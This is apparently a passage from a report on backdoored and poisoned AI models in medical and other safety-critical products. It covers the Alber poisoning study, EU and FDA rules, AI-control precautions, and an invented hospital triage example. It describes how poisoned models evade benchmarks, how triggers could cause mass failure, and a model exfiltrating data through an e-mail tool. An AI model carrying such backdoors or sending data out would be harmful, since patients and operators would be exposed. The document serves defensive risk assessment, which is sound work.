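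The formula is misleading for a backdoor, because an attacker can choose when the trigger appears. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so ten failures spread over a year could become thousands in an hour. The company should also ask who can put a trigger in front of the model. That could be anyone who can put a sticker on a road sign, in the case of a car, or anyone whose words end up in a patient's record, in the case of a medical adviser.

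Having a person check the output helps less than one might expect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 50 physicians. A language model alone made the right diagnosis about 90% of the time, yet the physicians who used it were no more accurate than those who did not. The physicians who used it also tended to settle on a narrower list of diagnoses, which raises the concern that they relied on the model too much.

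A product can also be riskier than its name suggests. A writing aid that drafts hospital discharge summaries, for example, is closer to a medical adviser. In another study that Artsi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 wrote summaries of 100 emergency visits, and only 33% were free of errors. Some included invented follow-up appointments, and others left out findings such as a heart murmur. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are much better, but an error in such a document can still reach a patient.

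### The study of poisoned medical text

The best-known experiment on poisoning in medicine appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the hospital where the research group works, identifies the dataset as the Pile.

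Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made the models more harmful. Artsi and colleagues report a 4.8% increase in harmful answers but don't say whether it is relative or in percentage points. For a clean model that gave harmful answers to 10% of questions, poisoning would raise the rate to about 10.5% if the increase is relative, or 14.8% if it is in percentage points. Either way, most answers would be no worse than before.

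TechSpot reported that the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. This is more surprising than a backdoored model passing a test, because the poison needed no trigger and affected answers to ordinary questions about the targeted subjects. Medical benchmarks are mostly exam questions with fixed answers, which may explain why they did not detect harmful advice in freely written answers. Changing the prompts and training the models further on instructions did not fix the problem.

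Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, so 0.001% is not a threshold.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that requires no knowledge of how the model was trained. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks up the stated relationships between them in the graph, and flags any it cannot find. According to NYU Langone, this works almost in real time on an ordinary computer.

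Artsi and colleagues report that the check had a recall of 91.9%, meaning it missed about eight in 100 harmful items, and a precision of 81.3%. The precision would probably be much lower in a real product. If half of the test items were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one answer in 1,000 is harmful in real use, about one warning in 230 would be correct. The check could also miss dangerous omissions, because advice that fails to mention calling an ambulance may contain no false statements.

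*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, October 2025) reports that poisoned fine-tuning data can corrupt medical models without markedly reducing their performance. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about models that predict deaths in hospital.

An August 2026 article, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes from the Alber study that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and comparing their answers with medical databases. It warns that for tools that look up documents or take actions, malicious instructions in the documents they read are often a more urgent danger than poisoned training data. Backdoor scanning alone would not protect a hospital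 from that risk.

Nobody has shown how often such failures hurt patients. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, found a lack of direct evidence that incorrect AI advice had led to delayed treatment, hospital stays or deaths. Far more studies have tested whether answers are accurate than have tracked what happens to patients, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the advice is safe. Alber and colleagues also measured how much harmful text models produced, rather than harm to patients.

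### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act contains explicit duties on poisoned data, but they do not apply yet. Article 10, which covers data quality, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and test data, including its origin and how they labelled and cleaned it (European Commission, *Article 10*). The data must be representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The provenance records described earlier would help a developer prove this.

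According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify a scanner, test or acceptable failure rate, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about what is appropriate. It does mention backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to make a product robust.

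These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

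The Omnibus also clarifies which AI components of a product count as safety components. A feature that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Medical devices remain subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the industry association MedTech Europe reported with disappointment in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). A separate proposal, still not adopted in July 2026, would remove most of those duties. It would move medical devices into the part of the Act that applies only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Commission could later restore some of the duties, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard. In the meantime, existing medical device laws still require manufacturers to control risks to patients.

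Cars and aircraft are already in that part of the Act, so Articles 10 and 15 do not bind their makers directly. When the EU writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance in 2024 distinguishing AI that assists a person from AI that works with one as a team. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on more detailed specifications, which remain proposals until EASA adopts a final version.

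The most specific document on AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, a safety specification published in December 2024. It includes how to specify and check training data, but focuses more on faults than on attacks. It is voluntary, although a customer can make it binding through a contract. The binding security rule in the EU is UN Regulation No. 155, which requires car makers to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers.

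In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical devices recommends ways to comply with the law but is not itself binding. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final guidance, describes how a manufacturer can agree on certain future changes with the FDA in advance, such as retraining on new data. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

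Broader FDA guidance on the whole life of an AI device, in draft since January 2025, includes data poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should consider. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported for MedTech Dive in April that the agency planned to issue a final version and that AI was among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. For generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper, in which it asked in August for views on assessing risk, testing devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards.

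| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, with duties starting in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, from those dates |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, August 2025 | No |
| FDA guidance on the life of an AI device | Draft, January 2025 | No |
| FDA paper on generative AI | Consultation, August 2026 | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | Published, December 2024 | No, unless a contract requires it |
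| EASA's detailed specifications for AI | Proposal, November 2025 | Not until EASA adopts them |

### Precautions that work without finding the backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne recommend an approach called AI control, in which developers accept that they may never be certain about a model and concentrate on blocking harmful behaviour while people are using it. Similarly, a lift has a brake that grips the rails if the lift falls too fast, whether the cable was worn, badly made or sabotaged.

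The easiest precaution is to give the model few permissions. Kaplan's drug-development model could send data out because it had an e-mail tool. A medical adviser with read-only access to a patient's list of medicines can still give bad advice, but it cannot change a prescription by itself.

An independent safety mechanism can override the model. In an insulin pump, this could be a simple circuit that prevents the pump from delivering more than a fixed dose per hour, regardless of the software's output. In a car, it could be an emergency brake with its own radar. The mechanism needs its own measurements, because a brake that relied on the model's description of the road would share the model's mistakes. It also protects only against dangers its designers can define in advance, so a dose limit doesn't help a patient who needs insulin and gets none.

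Developers can also compare the model with a second system. Suppose each system misses one emergency in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same emergency only once in a million cases. Engineers allow for shared causes with a formula such as

chance that both fail ≈ c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

where p is the failure rate of each system and c is the share of failures that have a common cause. If c is just 10%, both systems fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. Two models fine-tuned from the same backdoored download could fail together almost every time the trigger appears. The second system should therefore have a different publisher and different training data, or use hand-written rules instead of machine learning. When the two disagree, the product should take the safer option or ask a person.

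Before giving a model any authority, the developer can run it on real cases while nobody handling them sees or acts on its answers. This silent trial reveals ordinary faults that a test set may miss, such as confusion over local terms. Because the inputs are real, it is also harder for the model to behave differently under test. But the trial will not reveal a backdoor unless someone happens to supply the trigger.

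A staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can reach. If a fault harms one patient in 10,000, the chance that it harms anyone among the first 500 is about 5%, so 500 patients without an incident would be very weak evidence that no such fault exists. The developer should decide whether to move to the next stage by weighing the benefits against the extra exposure, and not treat a first week without incidents as proof of safety.

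After release, someone has to watch for unexpected behaviour, collect user reports and have the authority to stop the product. Artsi and colleagues note that the World Health Organization recommends continuous monitoring in real use and a way to update or withdraw a model.

Staff should practise switching to the previous version or working without the model, because they may be out of practice. The previous version is a poor fallback if it came from the same suspect download. Switching back also doesn't undo an injury, so a fallback is more useful in a product whose mistakes people can correct.

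### An invented example: a hospital's triage model

In this invented example, a hospital in the EU treats 80,000 emergency patients a year. Nurses sort them into five priority levels (triage). The hospital downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 20,000 old patient records to recommend a level for each patient.

| Evidence the hospital has | What it supports | What is missing |
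|---|---|---|
| The publisher's signature is valid, and the weights are in a safe format | Nobody replaced the files after signing | The publisher's training data |
| The 20,000 records match a signed manifest, and doctors reviewed 500 | Nobody changed the records after approval | A review of the other 19,500 |
| A backdoor scanner found nothing | No sign of the fixed, memorised triggers it can detect | Triggers that depend on a subject or situation |
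| No dangerous mistakes on 3,000 patients from another hospital | A rate below about 0.1% for similar patients | Results for patients whose records contain a trigger |
| 6,000 comparisons in which one irrelevant detail changed | No large effect from the 30 details tested | Details that nobody thought to change |

The hospital adapted the comparisons in the last row from research on bias. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 social profiles. The recommendations changed with the profile even though the medical facts stayed the same. The hospital varied 30 details in 200 cases, including the patient's background, the clinic that referred them and the brand of a medicine. These comparisons can reveal an unfair model as well as some backdoors.

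The 0.1% limit comes from the rule of three. It is much too high for a system that works alone, because it would allow up to 80 dangerous mistakes a year. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 patients without a dangerous mistake, which is nearly four years' worth of patients.

The hospital therefore decides separately on each way of using the model.

| Proposed use | Decision | Main reason |
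|---|---|---|
| Set priorities without a nurse | Refuse | Nobody would be in a position to catch a missed emergency |
| Advise a nurse to lower a priority | Refuse | A busy nurse might accept advice that leaves an emergency in the waiting room |
| Advise a nurse to raise a priority | Release with restrictions, after a silent trial | A mistake mainly costs staff time |

Under the restricted plan, the nurse records a priority before seeing the model's advice, and the software cannot lower it. If a backdoor makes the model ignore certain patients, those patients still receive the priority the nurse gave them. This protection would weaken if nurses became less careful because they expected the model to catch their mistakes, so the hospital will keep checking a sample of their first decisions.

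A backdoor could also raise the priority of too many patients, which would make those with real emergencies wait longer. The hospital sees about 220 emergency patients a day. If the model recommends raising the priority of more than 15 of them, the software switches the advice off and alerts the doctor in charge. Separately, a short program with no machine learning moves patients with dangerously low oxygen or blood pressure to the top of the list. It would not help a stroke patient with normal readings, so it cannot replace the nurse.

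The silent trial lasts four weeks and covers about 6,100 patients. It could reveal problems that the publisher never tested for. In Britain, for example, "OD" in a medical note can mean "once daily", while in North America it often means the right eye. Before the trial begins, the hospital writes down its conditions for release:

- The files in use have the same hashes as the files it tested.
- No warning from a scanner, audit or reviewer remains unexplained.
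- The model identifies at least half of the emergencies that nurses rated too low.
- It stays below 15 recommendations a day.
- Staff have switched it off in a drill and continued to work safely.
- A named doctor can stop it at any time without asking for permission.

If a scanner had produced a warning that the hospital could not explain, the hospital would reject the model even for restricted use and choose another. It would not try to remove the suspected backdoor, because it could not reliably confirm that the removal had worked.

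The hospital must also work out its legal position. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a sensitive use (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, say only that triage systems "may qualify" as high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke, one triage module can make a whole connected system high-risk under the draft guidelines. The hospital should plan for the earlier date, December 2027.

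If the hospital turned a general model into a triage system, it would probably take on the developer's legal duties. The amended Act requires a high-risk system's developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. Free open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless they are general-purpose AI models. But a company that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its AI system does not have to help someone who turns it into a high-risk system, so the hospital should check the publisher's terms before fine-tuning.

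The position of a similar American hospital is less settled. In RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He thinks these models should be neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### Delay can also harm patients

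Each month of checking makes patients wait longer for a tool that might help them. The Petrie-Flom Center notes that medical technology companies have long made this argument about overlapping rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too lax, could delay patients' access. The Chamber's members include device makers, who gain from faster approval, but that does not make the argument wrong.

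The argument against delay can be strong, as the invented hospital shows. Suppose its nurses rate 40 emergencies a year too low, and the model would catch half of them. A three-month delay would then leave five patients without that help. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a backdoor, which would harm 50 patients before anyone stopped it. The expected harm is 0.05 patients, a hundredth of the number affected by the delay. On these figures, the hospital should not spend another three months looking for a backdoor.

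However, both sides of that calculation are uncertain. The trial with 50 physicians suggests that an accurate model does not automatically improve care. Nobody has the data to support an estimate of one in 1,000 for the chance of a backdoor. An attacker who learned the trigger could also use it against every hospital with the same model at once, and a calculation for one hospital leaves out how much harder it is to treat patients when neighbouring hospitals fail on the same day.

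The better reply is that caution need not mean waiting. In this example, the whole medical benefit comes from raising priorities that nurses set too low, and the restricted version already does that. The hospital gives up some savings in staff time by not letting the model work alone. The Chamber itself supports the FDA's idea of judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a mistake would be, which leads to much the same distinction.

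Some checks are also worth much more than others for the time they take. Comparing hashes takes minutes. The four-week silent trial could show that the model misreads the hospital's notes, which would change the decision. Another four weeks of random prompts would almost certainly miss a rare trigger and leave the decision unchanged, so the hospital would delay care and learn very little.
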